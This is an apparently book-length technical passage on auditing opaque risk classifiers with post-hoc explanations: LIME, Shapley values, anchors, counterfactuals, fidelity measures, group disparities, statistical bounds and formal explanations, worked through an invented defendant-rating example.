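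Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated readers who saw an explanation of one case and applied it to new ones. On the prison data, readers with anchors predicted the classifiers' decisions correctly 93% to 96% of the time. Readers who applied LIME's linear formula to every new case were right 66% to 77% of the time. But the average anchor applied to only 6.8% of new cases for a logistic regression and 1.1% for a neural network. Ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half the cases for a boosted-tree model.

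Anchors work worst for borderline decisions. In a data set on incomes, one man had an estimated 57% chance of earning over $50,000, so almost any change to his data would have changed the prediction. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, his country and his blue-collar job, which made it little more than a description of him.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without having to understand how the classifier works internally.

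To find the change, they search for a new input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wanted and d measures how far x′ is from the real data x. They raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. For d, they suggest adding up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the population. A sum of this kind favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone, which makes the result easier to communicate.

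The 23-year-old has two counterfactuals of equal size. The rating would have been low if the person had been 25 or older, or if they had had no prior arrest. They can't act on either today. But if the arrest record belongs to someone else, the second counterfactual shows which mistake to dispute. Wachter and colleagues list checking the data for errors as an important use of the method.

They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because the nearest one may not be the most useful. Someone must then choose which ones to show, and a provider with an interest in the outcome may prefer some to others.

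The choice of distance measure also affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes to these inputs that would give five students an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, one student would have had to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. With the recommended distance, the same student needed only a higher exam score.

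For the two black students among the five, the recommended version changed their race to white as well as changing their exam score, which is direct evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race had no effect, because, as Wachter and colleagues stress, it describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. The 23-year-old's counterfactuals never include the charge, although it is the most influential feature in the classifier as a whole.

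### Four answers about one person

| Method | Question | Answer for the 23-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrow width | How does the rating respond to small changes? | under 25: 1; prior arrest: 1; charge: 0 |
| Shapley values | How does each fact account for the gap from the average? | under 25: +0.29; prior arrest: +0.29; non-violent charge: −0.21 |
| Anchor | Which facts are enough for this rating? | under 25 and prior arrest |
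| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that gives a low rating? | aged 25 or over, or no prior arrest |

Both rows are correct, although the non-violent charge has no weight in the first and clearly favours the person in the second. The first row reflects that changing the charge would not change this person's rating. The second reflects that people with non-violent charges get high ratings far less often than others, so learning about the charge lowers the expected rating of someone about whom we know nothing else.

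The explanations differ more for a person whom the classifier would rate high on either of two separate grounds. An example is another 23-year-old with a prior arrest, this time facing a violent charge. No single change produces a low rating, so a linear fit to this person and their three nearest neighbours gives every feature a weight of zero. The Shapley values are 0.21 for the charge and 0.08 for each of the other two features. The anchor is "violent charge" alone, with a coverage of 0.5. A counterfactual has to change both the charge and either the age or the record.

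An auditor should therefore decide what they need to know before choosing a method. The list of zeros would mislead nearly everybody. A defendant who suspects an error in the file needs a counterfactual, and someone who wants to know which other defendants would get the same rating for the same reasons needs an anchor.

### Disagreement on real models

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The data scientists counted two explanations as disagreeing if they differed in which features were most important, in the order of those features, or in whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. Almost none compared the numbers themselves, since LIME's weights and Shapley values are on different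 scales.

The researchers then measured disagreement on several models. One was a neural network trained on seven features of 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one high or low risk. They explained its predictions with six methods and compared how the methods ranked the features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

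That result is less worrying for auditors than it sounds. An auditor with only query access could run just two of the six methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, and these agreed closely on an image classifier, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The other four use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input and usually require access to the model's internals.

LIME and SHAP agreed less well in a recent test on credit risk. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that their overall top ten features had eight in common, but the correlation between their rankings was 0.43, which could easily be due to chance. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. An auditor could use either list to decide which features to investigate, but should not report one feature as "the main reason" for the ratings.

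*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between two methods is informative only if both use the same baseline, vary the inputs in the same way and define a feature's contribution in the same way. Otherwise they compute different quantities, which need not match. The paper recommends checking these settings before drawing any conclusion from a mismatch. In the invented example, changing the comparison group alone moved the credit for the prior arrest from 0.29 to 0.

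Practitioners seldom resolve disagreements this way. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions, the participants chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the conflicts that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is a bad habit for an auditor, who is looking for behaviour that nobody expected.

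Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 data sets to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the models' three most important features according to SHAP differed by at least one, and in 8% they had none in common. The SHAP values were correct for each model. So an auditor who cannot query a classifier, and instead builds another model that gives the same ratings, cannot assume that the classifier gives them for the same reasons.

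### Different answers from one method

LIME can also give different explanations for the same decision, because it generates its variations at random. In *S-LIME* (2021), researchers ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer data set, selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run, and even their order varied. The Lasso makes the problem worse, since it may select a feature that looks useful only in one run's random sample.

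An auditor can measure how stable an explanation is by generating it repeatedly. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes one index for whether repeated runs select the same features and another for whether they give a feature similar weights. Having separate indices lets the auditor see which kind of stability has failed.

Patel's experiment, published in November 2026, found less instability. It used LIME and Kernel SHAP to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, with 5,000 variations for each LIME explanation. Between two runs on the same person, the typical rank correlation of the features was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP, and the top three features were usually the same. However, there were only 12 features, and LIME had to weight all of them instead of using the Lasso to select a few, which removed a possible source of variation. The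 two methods also had different query budgets, so the comparison between them holds only for those settings.

The sizes of the contributions were less dependable than their ranking. Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three broad bands and passed it to the same forest. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people, but age's share of the SHAP attribution typically moved by about five percentage points. Most milder versions of this change affected LIME's results less than rerunning LIME did, so an auditor without a repeat run could easily have mistaken that noise for an effect of the change.

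Some variants of LIME are designed to make its explanations more stable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists more than a dozen variants, including S-LIME, which sets the number of variations as it runs, and DLIME, which chooses its variations by a fixed procedure. A fixed procedure always returns the same explanation, but that explanation can still describe the classifier poorly.

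### Better-fitting local surrogates

Poor fit is the other main complaint about LIME. In Patel's experiment, the typical linear surrogate accounted for only 55% of the variation in the forest's output over the weighted neighbourhood. Recent successors try to improve the fit by replacing the linear model, the sampling, or both.

HF-LIME, which Shrestha and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes both the sampling and the surrogate model. Ordinary LIME draws variations from the whole range of the data and then gives most of them very little weight. HF-LIME draws them from a ball around the case, by picking a random direction and a random distance. It then fits a MARS model (multivariate adaptive regression splines), which is a sum of bent lines. A term such as max(0, age − 25) is zero up to age 25 and rises from there, and the model can also multiply terms to represent features that act in combination.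 A surrogate with enough such products could reproduce the invented classifier exactly, and the choice of σ would then no longer matter.

Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five data sets, with three types of classifier and six widths. Its typical error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average and 32% lower than that of LEMON, a 2023 method that uses the same sampling but keeps the linear surrogate. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling accounts for much of the improvement.

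The gains were sometimes large. For a neural network that classified breast tumours, LIME at its default width had a typical error of 0.985 in predicting probabilities, which range from 0 to 1. HF-LIME reduced this error to 0.287. LEMON's error was lower still in that test, at 0.228, although the paper claims that HF-LIME had the lowest error throughout. Shrestha and colleagues regard MARS as about as interpretable as a linear model, but they did not test whether people can read the results.

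Bouyahia and Kalogeratos keep LIME's general procedure but replace the linear model with a neural decision tree. They fit an ordinary tree to the weighted variations, then convert it into a small neural network in which each yes-or-no split becomes a gradual transition. They adjust all the splits together to bring the network's outputs closer to the classifier's. In March 2026 they reported tests on eight data sets, measuring fidelity as the share of variation in the opaque model's outputs that the surrogate reproduced.

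The neural tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets. The largest gain was on California house prices, where fidelity rose from 0.297 to 0.960. An ordinary tree reached 0.890 there, so most of that gain came from using a nonlinear surrogate. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate did better, at 0.865 against 0.713. An auditor cannot assume that the more flexible model will fit better, so should try both.

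The extra flexibility also made the explanations less repeatable. On all eight data sets, repeated runs of the neural tree agreed less with each other than repeated runs of the linear surrogate did. The difference was usually small, but on images of handwritten digits the average similarity between runs fell from 0.980 to 0.816, on a scale where 1 means that the features' relative weights are identical. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variety can raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That may be true for a researcher who runs the method many times and compares the results, but a defendant who receives a single explanation cannot tell whether another run would have given different reasons.

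## How is fidelity measured, and what can a high score hide?

Researchers measure fidelity in different ways. Craven and Shavlik counted how often a tree and its network gave the same class. Shrestha and colleagues computed the typical difference between the surrogate's and the classifier's predicted probabilities, over 50,000 new cases generated within a fixed distance of the person. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used the share of variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduced. A surrogate can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

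### Three measures

The rate of agreement, the share of cases that the classifier f and the surrogate g put in the same class, ignores how far apart their scores are. The mean squared difference,

D(g, f) = (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²

does take the scores into account, and its square root is a typical error in the units of the score. R² divides this difference by the variance of the classifier's outputs:

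R² = 1 − D(g, f) / Var(f)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the classifier's outputs perfectly. An R² of 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the classifier's average output, and a negative value means it does worse.

The table shows the measures for two surrogates of the invented classifier, the one-question rule and the additive model. For the additive model, a score of 0.5 or more counts as high.

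| Measure | "High if the charge is violent" | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of agreement | 87.5% | 100% |
| Mean squared difference | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| R² | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The additive model's R² is well below 1 despite the perfect agreement, because its score is off by 0.5 for the 23-year-old and by 0.25 for four other combinations.

A rate of agreement also needs something to compare it with. Rating everyone high would agree with the invented classifier 62.5% of the time. If a real classifier rated 95% of people low risk, a "surrogate" that rated everyone low would have 95% fidelity and explain nothing. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore proposes dividing the surrogate's error by that of a simple reference predictor r, which the auditor has to name:

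skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

If the reference is "everyone high", the violent-charge rule has a skill of 1 − 0.125/0.375, or 0.67. R² is the same calculation with the classifier's average output as the reference.

### Which cases count

Each of these measures is an average, so it depends on the cases included. The violent-charge rule disagrees with the classifier only on defendants under 25 with a prior arrest and a non-violent charge. If they make up 5% of one court's defendants and 40% of another's, the rule has 95% fidelity in the first court and 60% in the second, although the classifier and the rule are the same in both.

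A local surrogate's average fidelity can hide a poor fit near the person whose decision needs explaining. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, then picked 50 points to which the network gave a probability of about 0.5. Around each point, he fitted a simple surrogate to 3,000 random variations and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The mean squared difference between surrogate and network was 0.054 overall but 0.109 among the variations closest to the point. Only 4.3% of the variations were that close, so they had little effect on the average. Skill relative to a constant prediction fell from 0.74 overall to 0.26 close to the point.

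These were all borderline cases, where the network's output changes quickly. The contrast may be smaller for clear-cut cases, but a person whose score is just above a threshold has a particularly good reason to ask for an explanation.

The test cases should also be possible. In a second experiment, Burger added random noise to five numerical features in real people's income records. About 73% of the resulting records were impossible, usually because they contained a negative capital gain or loss. Most people have zero for both, so the noise makes each one negative half the time. Preserving the correlations between features did not help, but drawing on the real records of similar people produced no impossible cases.

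The problem depends heavily on the features. When Burger ran LIME's own sampler on six features that did not include capital gains or losses, only 0.2% of the generated cases were impossible, but an anomaly detector flagged 36% as unusual, compared with 10% of real records. Auditors of criminal risk scores should check for both impossible and unusual cases, since many defendants have no previous convictions and a negative count is impossible.

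### Gaps between groups

The violent-charge rule's 87.5% fidelity is the average of 100% for people aged 25 or older and 75% for those under 25. Even the 75% overstates how well the rule tracks the classifier, because the classifier gives a high rating to three of the four combinations for young people, and a surrogate that rated every young person high would agree with it just as often. With "everyone high" as the reference, the rule's skill is 1 for the older group and 0 for the younger one.

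Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define two measures of gaps in fidelity between groups. One is how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below overall fidelity, which is 12.5 percentage points here. The other is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups, which is 25 points here.

A fidelity gap can also distort an auditor's conclusions about discrimination. The invented classifier rates 75% of young people and 50% of older people high risk. The surrogate rates 50% of both groups high risk, so an auditor using it would find no difference between them. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in a surrogate's estimate of such a difference equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, where ratings that are too high count as positive errors and ratings that are too low count as negative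 ones. The direction of the errors therefore matters as well as their number. If a surrogate is wrong about 10% of each group, but its errors are all too low in one group and all too high in the other, its fidelity is 90% for both groups and its estimate of the difference between them is off by 20 percentage points.

They then measured the gaps on four data sets. The table shows how many percentage points the worst-served group's agreement rate fell below the average when the opaque model was a neural network.

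| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law student passes the bar exam | five racial groups | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Income over $50,000 | men and women | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Death in intensive care | men and women | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The small gaps for reoffending are reassuring, but that data set had only six features. On the intensive-care data, local explanations that used fewer of the available features had larger gaps. An auditor who uses a handful of features to summarise a score with over a hundred inputs may therefore see larger gaps. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority, so the auditor has to check every group. Giving more weight to badly fitted cases during training narrowed some gaps but did not close them all.

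Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulations to look for causes of gaps in explanation fidelity between groups. The gaps grew when the groups had different distributions of features, when the link between features and outcome differed between groups, and when the data left out relevant features. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. All three conditions are likely in criminal records.

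Whether a method shows a gap can depend on the measure. Balagopalan and colleagues found no gap for SHAP when it used all the features, because Shapley values always add up to the classifier's output. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), which also measured properties such as stability and sparsity, found that SHAP was among the methods more likely to show disparities.

Similar disparities occur with text classifiers. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six explanation methods on five language models. In one task, the models predicted reoffending from COMPAS records rewritten as short descriptions. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing the words that an explanation ranked as important and recording how much the prediction changed. On this task, 63% of runs showed a statistically significant difference in faithfulness between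 men and women. When the words were partly masked instead of removed, fewer than 40% did. The men's and women's records differed in more than gender, so these figures do not isolate its effect. In another task, however, the sentences for men and women were identical except for the gendered words, and differences were even more common.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Some explanations, such as a stated reason for a decision, make no numerical prediction that an auditor can compare with the classifier's output. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two tests that need only the decisions and the explanations:

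- Consistency is the share of people given the same explanation as this person who also get the same decision.
- Sufficiency is the share of people for whom this person's explanation is true who get the same decision, whatever explanation they received themselves.

Averaging either figure over everyone gives a score for the whole explanation system.

Suppose the provider of the invented classifier gives the reason "violent charge" to everyone who faces one, "prior arrest" to the 23-year-old, and "non-violent charge" to everyone rated low. Consistency is perfect, since no two people given the same reason get different ratings. But "prior arrest" is also true of a 40-year-old with a prior arrest and a non-violent charge, whom the classifier rates low. Of the four combinations that include a prior arrest, three get a high rating, so the sufficiency of the 23-year-old's explanation is 75%. The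 anchor "under 25 and prior arrest" has a sufficiency of 100%. For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision.

Consistency is a weak test by itself. A provider could pass it by giving one stock reason for every high rating and another for every low one.

When the explanation is a branch of a surrogate tree, the two tests give the same result, because the explanation is true of exactly the people who receive it. The violent-charge rule scores 100% for people with a violent charge. Among the four combinations without one, the classifier rates three low and one, the 23-year-old, high, so the score is 75% for each of the three and 25% for the 23-year-old. The average is 81%, somewhat below the rate of agreement, and the individual scores show whose explanation is poor.

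SHAP has perfect consistency by definition, since two people with the same Shapley values must have the same output. This doesn't help an auditor much if no two people have the same values. When Dasgupta and colleagues estimated SHAP's consistency from samples of six data sets, the highest estimate was 0.03, because their estimator scores an explanation that occurs only once as zero. Coarse rounding raised the estimate to 0.95 for income data but left it at 0 for a chess data set. They also prove that no finite sample can establish the consistency or sufficiency of explanations that are all different.

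The results of both tests also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two populations with different shares of high earners. Of the four methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in one population and SHAP in the other. An auditor therefore cannot choose a method based on its faithfulness in a different population.

### Faithful to the model but worse at its task

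Even a surrogate with high fidelity in every group may miss the part of the model that makes it useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate's fidelity, measured as R² against the network, was 0.92. Eshbaugh then compared three models with the real costs:

| Model | R² against real costs |
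|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The network beat the ordinary linear model because it had learned something that a linear formula cannot represent. The surrogate could not represent it either, and it predicted costs less accurately than a linear model trained without the network. The surrogate therefore shows roughly how the network behaves, but not what justifies using a network. If a provider defends a complicated classifier as more accurate, a surrogate with 92% fidelity may not help to examine that claim.

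Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house values, using only the middle 80% of areas by income. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth, even though the network predicted house values better than the surrogate in the middle range and worse in the richest tenth. In the poorest tenth, fidelity dropped to 0.29. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network behaving less linearly there, although R² can also fall because a model's outputs vary less within a narrow group.

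### The same outputs for different reasons

Although the additive surrogate matches all the invented classifier's ratings, the Shapley values calculated from its scores are wrong about the 23-year-old:

| | Under 25 | Prior arrest | Non-violent charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | +0.29 | +0.29 | −0.21 |
| Additive surrogate | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.375 |

For this person, the charge has the least influence of any feature on the classifier's output but by far the most on the surrogate's. Anchors and counterfactuals would be the same for both models because they depend only on the predicted classes, which match on every input. In practice, auditors cannot rely on this because they can usually confirm a match only on a sample of cases.

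*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared models that made the same prediction, and its results suggest that such mismatches are common. In 35.4% of its 93,510 comparisons, the two models' full rankings of features by Shapley value had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one. A feature's Shapley value can depend on the person's other features in a tree-based model but not in a linear one, where it is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. On COMPAS data, the main reason for a high-risk prediction was prior convictions in a tree-based model and age in a linear one.

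These models were trained separately on real outcomes. A surrogate fitted to a classifier's scores should match that classifier more closely, but a linear surrogate of a tree-based classifier still cannot represent interactions between features.

Two surrogates of the same classifier can also have nearly equal fidelity and give different reasons. In a third experiment, Burger fitted LIME's linear model around 250 people, first using the records of similar people and then using the same records with the values of some or all features shuffled between them. Shuffling changed the most important feature for 16% to 20% of people, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample. The mean squared difference from the classifier on real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so an auditor who looked only at fidelity would have had no basis for choosing between these explanations.

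The question is especially pressing for large language models, because researchers often study an open model and hope that the findings apply to a closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues tested how far they do in *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The distinction between outputs and reasons still applies here, although the open models are neither simple nor fitted to the closed one. The models' main task was to answer yes-or-no questions about a short passage. The researchers recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted.

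For the typical pair of models, one model's answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The figure was 45% for the effects of deleting a sentence and 17% for the effects of deleting a single word. Across all tests, the models' answers matched better than the effects of deletions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

Agreement on answers was high partly because both models tended to be right. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", agreement on answers fell to 50%, compared with 43% for the effects of deleting sentences. Among questions that both models answered correctly, however, the effects of deletions matched better than the strength of the answers. Risk scores may raise the same issue. If most cases are obviously high or low risk, two models can agree on nearly all of them and still treat the less obvious ones differently.

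Accuracy also varied widely by prompt. Chlenski and colleagues used an open Qwen model to identify the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o. Qwen was right 82% of the time when one sentence strongly supported its own answer, but only 47% otherwise. Its confidence in its answer did not predict when it would identify the right sentence. The study could not include the Claude or GPT-5 families because their providers do not reveal the probabilities the method requires.

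### What to state beside a fidelity figure

Burger recommends that an evaluator first specify the population the explanation is meant to describe, then test the surrogate on cases not used to fit it, both overall and on cases similar to that of the person concerned. The validity of the test cases and the stability of the explanation should be reported separately, since a combined score would hide which was poor. Balagopalan and colleagues add a measure of fidelity for each group, and Chlenski and colleagues advise reporting how far the surrogate and the classifier agree on reasons as well as outputs.

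An auditor with query access can check whether the surrogate shares the classifier's reasons much as Chlenski and colleagues did, by changing one feature at a time and comparing how the two respond. For the invented classifier, 12 pairs of people differ in a single feature, and the classifier rates the two people differently in five of those pairs. The violent-charge rule reproduces three of those differences and adds one that the classifier does not make.

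A full statement for that rule would look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Test cases | All eight combinations, equally weighted |
| Impossible test cases | None |
| Rate of agreement | 87.5% |
| Same measure for "everyone high" | 62.5% |
| Agreement by age | 25 or older: 100%; under 25: 75% |
| Direction of errors | Always too low |
| Agreement for the 23-year-old | No |
| Single changes that alter the classifier's rating | Three of five reproduced |

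No level of fidelity is high enough for every purpose. A regulator who wants a first impression of what drives the ratings might accept this surrogate, provided the report includes the line about age. The 23-year-old's lawyer should reject it, because it gives the wrong rating for the only case that matters to the client.

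## What can be proved about a surrogate's fidelity?

An auditor can state the exact fidelity of the violent-charge rule because the invented classifier has only eight possible inputs. Real classifiers have too many inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to test a sample or reason about the classifier's formula. A sample supports a claim about the average case, while reasoning about the formula can support a claim about every case but needs more access and computing time. Either claim holds only if the auditor studies the deployed classifier. Different guarantees apply when the provider supplies the explanations or has to prove its reasons in an exchange with the auditor.

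### A bound on the rate of agreement

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. If p is the surrogate's true rate of agreement with the classifier and p̂ is the rate in n random cases, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To keep this probability below δ, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

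For a margin of two percentage points (ε = 0.02) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), n is about 4,600. The formula does not include the number of features or the complexity of the classifier, so the same sample size is enough for a points table or a large neural network. Raising the confidence to 99.9% at the same margin roughly doubles the sample, to about 9,500 cases, while halving the margin to one point at 95% confidence quadruples it, to about 18,400.

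The auditor must draw the cases independently from the population the surrogate is meant to describe, and must not have used them to fit the surrogate. Using the same sample to pick the best of 100 surrogates also weakens the guarantee, because one of them may have done well by luck. With about 10,400 cases, the guarantee would hold for all 100 at once.

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the classifier on 98% of 4,600 cases. The auditor can then be 95% confident that it agrees for at least 96% of the population. In a county with 10,000 defendants, the surrogate could still get up to 400 people's ratings wrong, and the bound doesn't identify them. The 4% also isn't each defendant's chance of being one of them, because the surrogate is either always right or always wrong about a given defendant. The violent-charge rule, for example, is always wrong about the 23-year-old, however large the sample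 used to estimate its 87.5% agreement rate.

The margin is also much wider for small groups. If 5% of defendants belong to a group, a sample of 4,600 contains about 230 of them, and the margin for that group is nine points. Even a surrogate that matched the classifier on all 4,600 cases could disagree with it on about one defendant in 1,500.

An auditor with query access can check whether the surrogate gives a person the same rating as the classifier by submitting that person's data to the classifier. A match does not prove that the reasons for the rating are also the same.

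### The guarantee behind an anchor

An anchor comes with a guarantee about a single explanation. Since the auditor can only estimate a rule's precision, Ribeiro and colleagues require that a rule A reach the minimum precision τ with high probability:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

With their usual τ of 95%, they set δ to 5%.

The search for an anchor can be treated as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each candidate rule is an arm with unknown precision. To sample a rule, the algorithm generates a case that satisfies it and checks whether the classifier makes the same decision as it did for the person. The algorithm keeps an estimate of each rule's precision, with upper and lower confidence limits. In each round it samples the rule with the highest estimate and the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops comparing rules when the leader's lower limit exceeds the rival's upper limit or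 comes within a set tolerance of it. It then keeps sampling the leader until the lower limit passes the required precision τ, which makes the rule an anchor, or the upper limit falls below τ.

The closer a rule's true precision is to the threshold τ, the more queries are needed to show that the rule meets it. If a rule has no exceptions, 59 queries are enough to rule out a precision below 95% with 95% confidence. If its true precision is 96%, a bound of the kind the algorithm uses requires more than 2,600.

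The guarantee applies to cases the algorithm generates, which may differ from the people the classifier will rate. On the prison data, for instance, the neural network's anchors fell slightly short of the 95% target when applied to new people.

Anchors are also not guaranteed to be short. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) tested the method on decision trees, where the right answer is easy to check. The anchors were neither reliably precise nor short, and they often included features that the tree had not used for the person in question.

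### Short explanations from few queries

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, show why the search for anchors can go wrong. A classifier with many features might give a high rating if exactly one of two particular facts is true. Fixing any single fact, relevant or not, then leaves the chance of a high rating at one half. Because the search adds whichever fact raises precision most, it cannot distinguish the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones, and may add every irrelevant fact before it finds the two that matter.

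Their own algorithm measures stability instead of precision. It changes the facts at random, records how often the rating changes, and looks for the fact that, when held fixed, most reduces how often this happens. In the example, if each fact has a 10% chance of flipping, the rating changes 18% of the time. Fixing one of the two relevant facts lowers this to 10%, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 18%.

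Repeating this step follows one person's path down a surrogate tree without building the rest of the tree. A full tree with 30 levels of questions has over a billion leaves, but each person's path passes through only 30 questions. The algorithm then samples cases that share the chosen facts and returns the explanation only if it is precise enough. Because all the explanations come from the same tree, they are consistent with one another, which LIME does not ensure.

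The theorem uses C(f), the average number of facts needed to settle a decision completely. For the invented classifier it is 1.5, because one fact settles the rating of anyone with a violent charge and two facts settle everyone else's. Blanc and colleagues prove that, for at least a share 1 − δ of people, the algorithm finds a set of facts that determines the decision with an error of at most ε. The size of this set is at most a polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/δ, and does not depend on the classifier's number of features. The number of queries is also polynomial, but it grows with the number of features.

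This result is notable because several related problems are known to be intractable. For example, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the size of the shortest explanation for every person. Blanc and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing failures for a few people and by comparing each explanation's length with the classifier's average rather than with the shortest possible explanation for that person.

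An auditor cannot yet rely on the theorem in practice. It covers only yes-or-no features and assumes that all combinations of them are equally likely, which is true of the invented classifier but not of real defendants. The polynomials are also enormous. With ε and δ both at 10%, the bound on an explanation's length contains a factor of more than 10^50.

### Surrogates that match everywhere

An exact surrogate g matches the classifier f on every input in a stated domain, so there is no sampling error. Eight queries can confirm the match for the invented classifier, but proving it for a larger model usually requires the model's full formula.

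The best-known surrogate with provable fidelity is the born-again tree, a single decision tree that reproduces a whole random forest. The forest's thresholds divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and the forest's output is constant within each box. Vidal and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, find the smallest tree that gives every box the same class as the forest, by solving the problem for small groups of boxes and combining the solutions. Ten features with ten thresholds each already make 26 billion boxes. They tested the method on six data sets and left larger ones to future work. Pruning the trees made them much simpler without making their predictions worse, but a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest.

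Even checking a proposed surrogate can be hard. According to Vidal and Ferry, two trees can be quickly tested for equivalence by comparing their leaves, but deciding whether a tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Good solvers can still often handle problems of moderate size.

Other methods keep the forest but remove as many trees as possible without changing any decision. The program proposes a smaller forest, searches for an input that the two forests classify differently, adds that input to its list of constraints and tries again. A complete search that finds no such input proves that the two forests always make the same decision. The smaller forest may still be too large to read.

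Two methods from 2026 simplify the problem by requiring the surrogate to match the forest only on plausible inputs, and one of them also excludes inputs for which the forest's prediction is uncertain. This sensibly avoids spending effort on implausible cases, such as a 19-year-old with twenty convictions. But it also removes the guarantee for people with unusual records and for borderline cases, who may need it most.

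### Formal explanations

A formal explanation, or abductive explanation, is a minimal set S of a person's features that guarantees the decision. Every input x′ that agrees with the person's data x on all the features in S must have f(x′) = f(x). A formal explanation is like an anchor with 100% precision, except that its precision is proved rather than estimated by sampling.

The usual algorithm starts with all the person's facts and tries to drop them one at a time, using a solver to check whether any input that shares the remaining facts gets a different decision. For the 23-year-old, it can drop the charge, because everyone under 25 with a prior arrest is high risk. It has to keep the age, because a 40-year-old with a prior arrest and a non-violent charge is low risk, and it has to keep the prior arrest for a similar reason.

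A minimal explanation is not necessarily the smallest one, and it can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries to drop facts. The other 23-year-old has a prior arrest and a violent charge. If the algorithm tries to drop the charge first, it ends with "under 25 and prior arrest". If it tries to drop the age first, it ends with "violent charge". Both explanations are correct and neither contains a superfluous fact, so two honest auditors could prove different reasons for the same decision.

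For the same person, the rating stays high if only the age or only the charge varies, but it can fall if both do. An algorithm therefore cannot drop several facts just because each passed a separate check. Checking facts one after another avoids this mistake but is slow.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAME* that finding a formal explanation is tractable for some classifiers but computationally hard for random forests and neural networks. For neural networks, researchers therefore usually prove a weaker guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines the task so that the features outside the explanation may vary only within a small region around the person's own values. A yes-or-no feature cannot change by a small amount, so an auditor of a risk score would have to let such features take both values.

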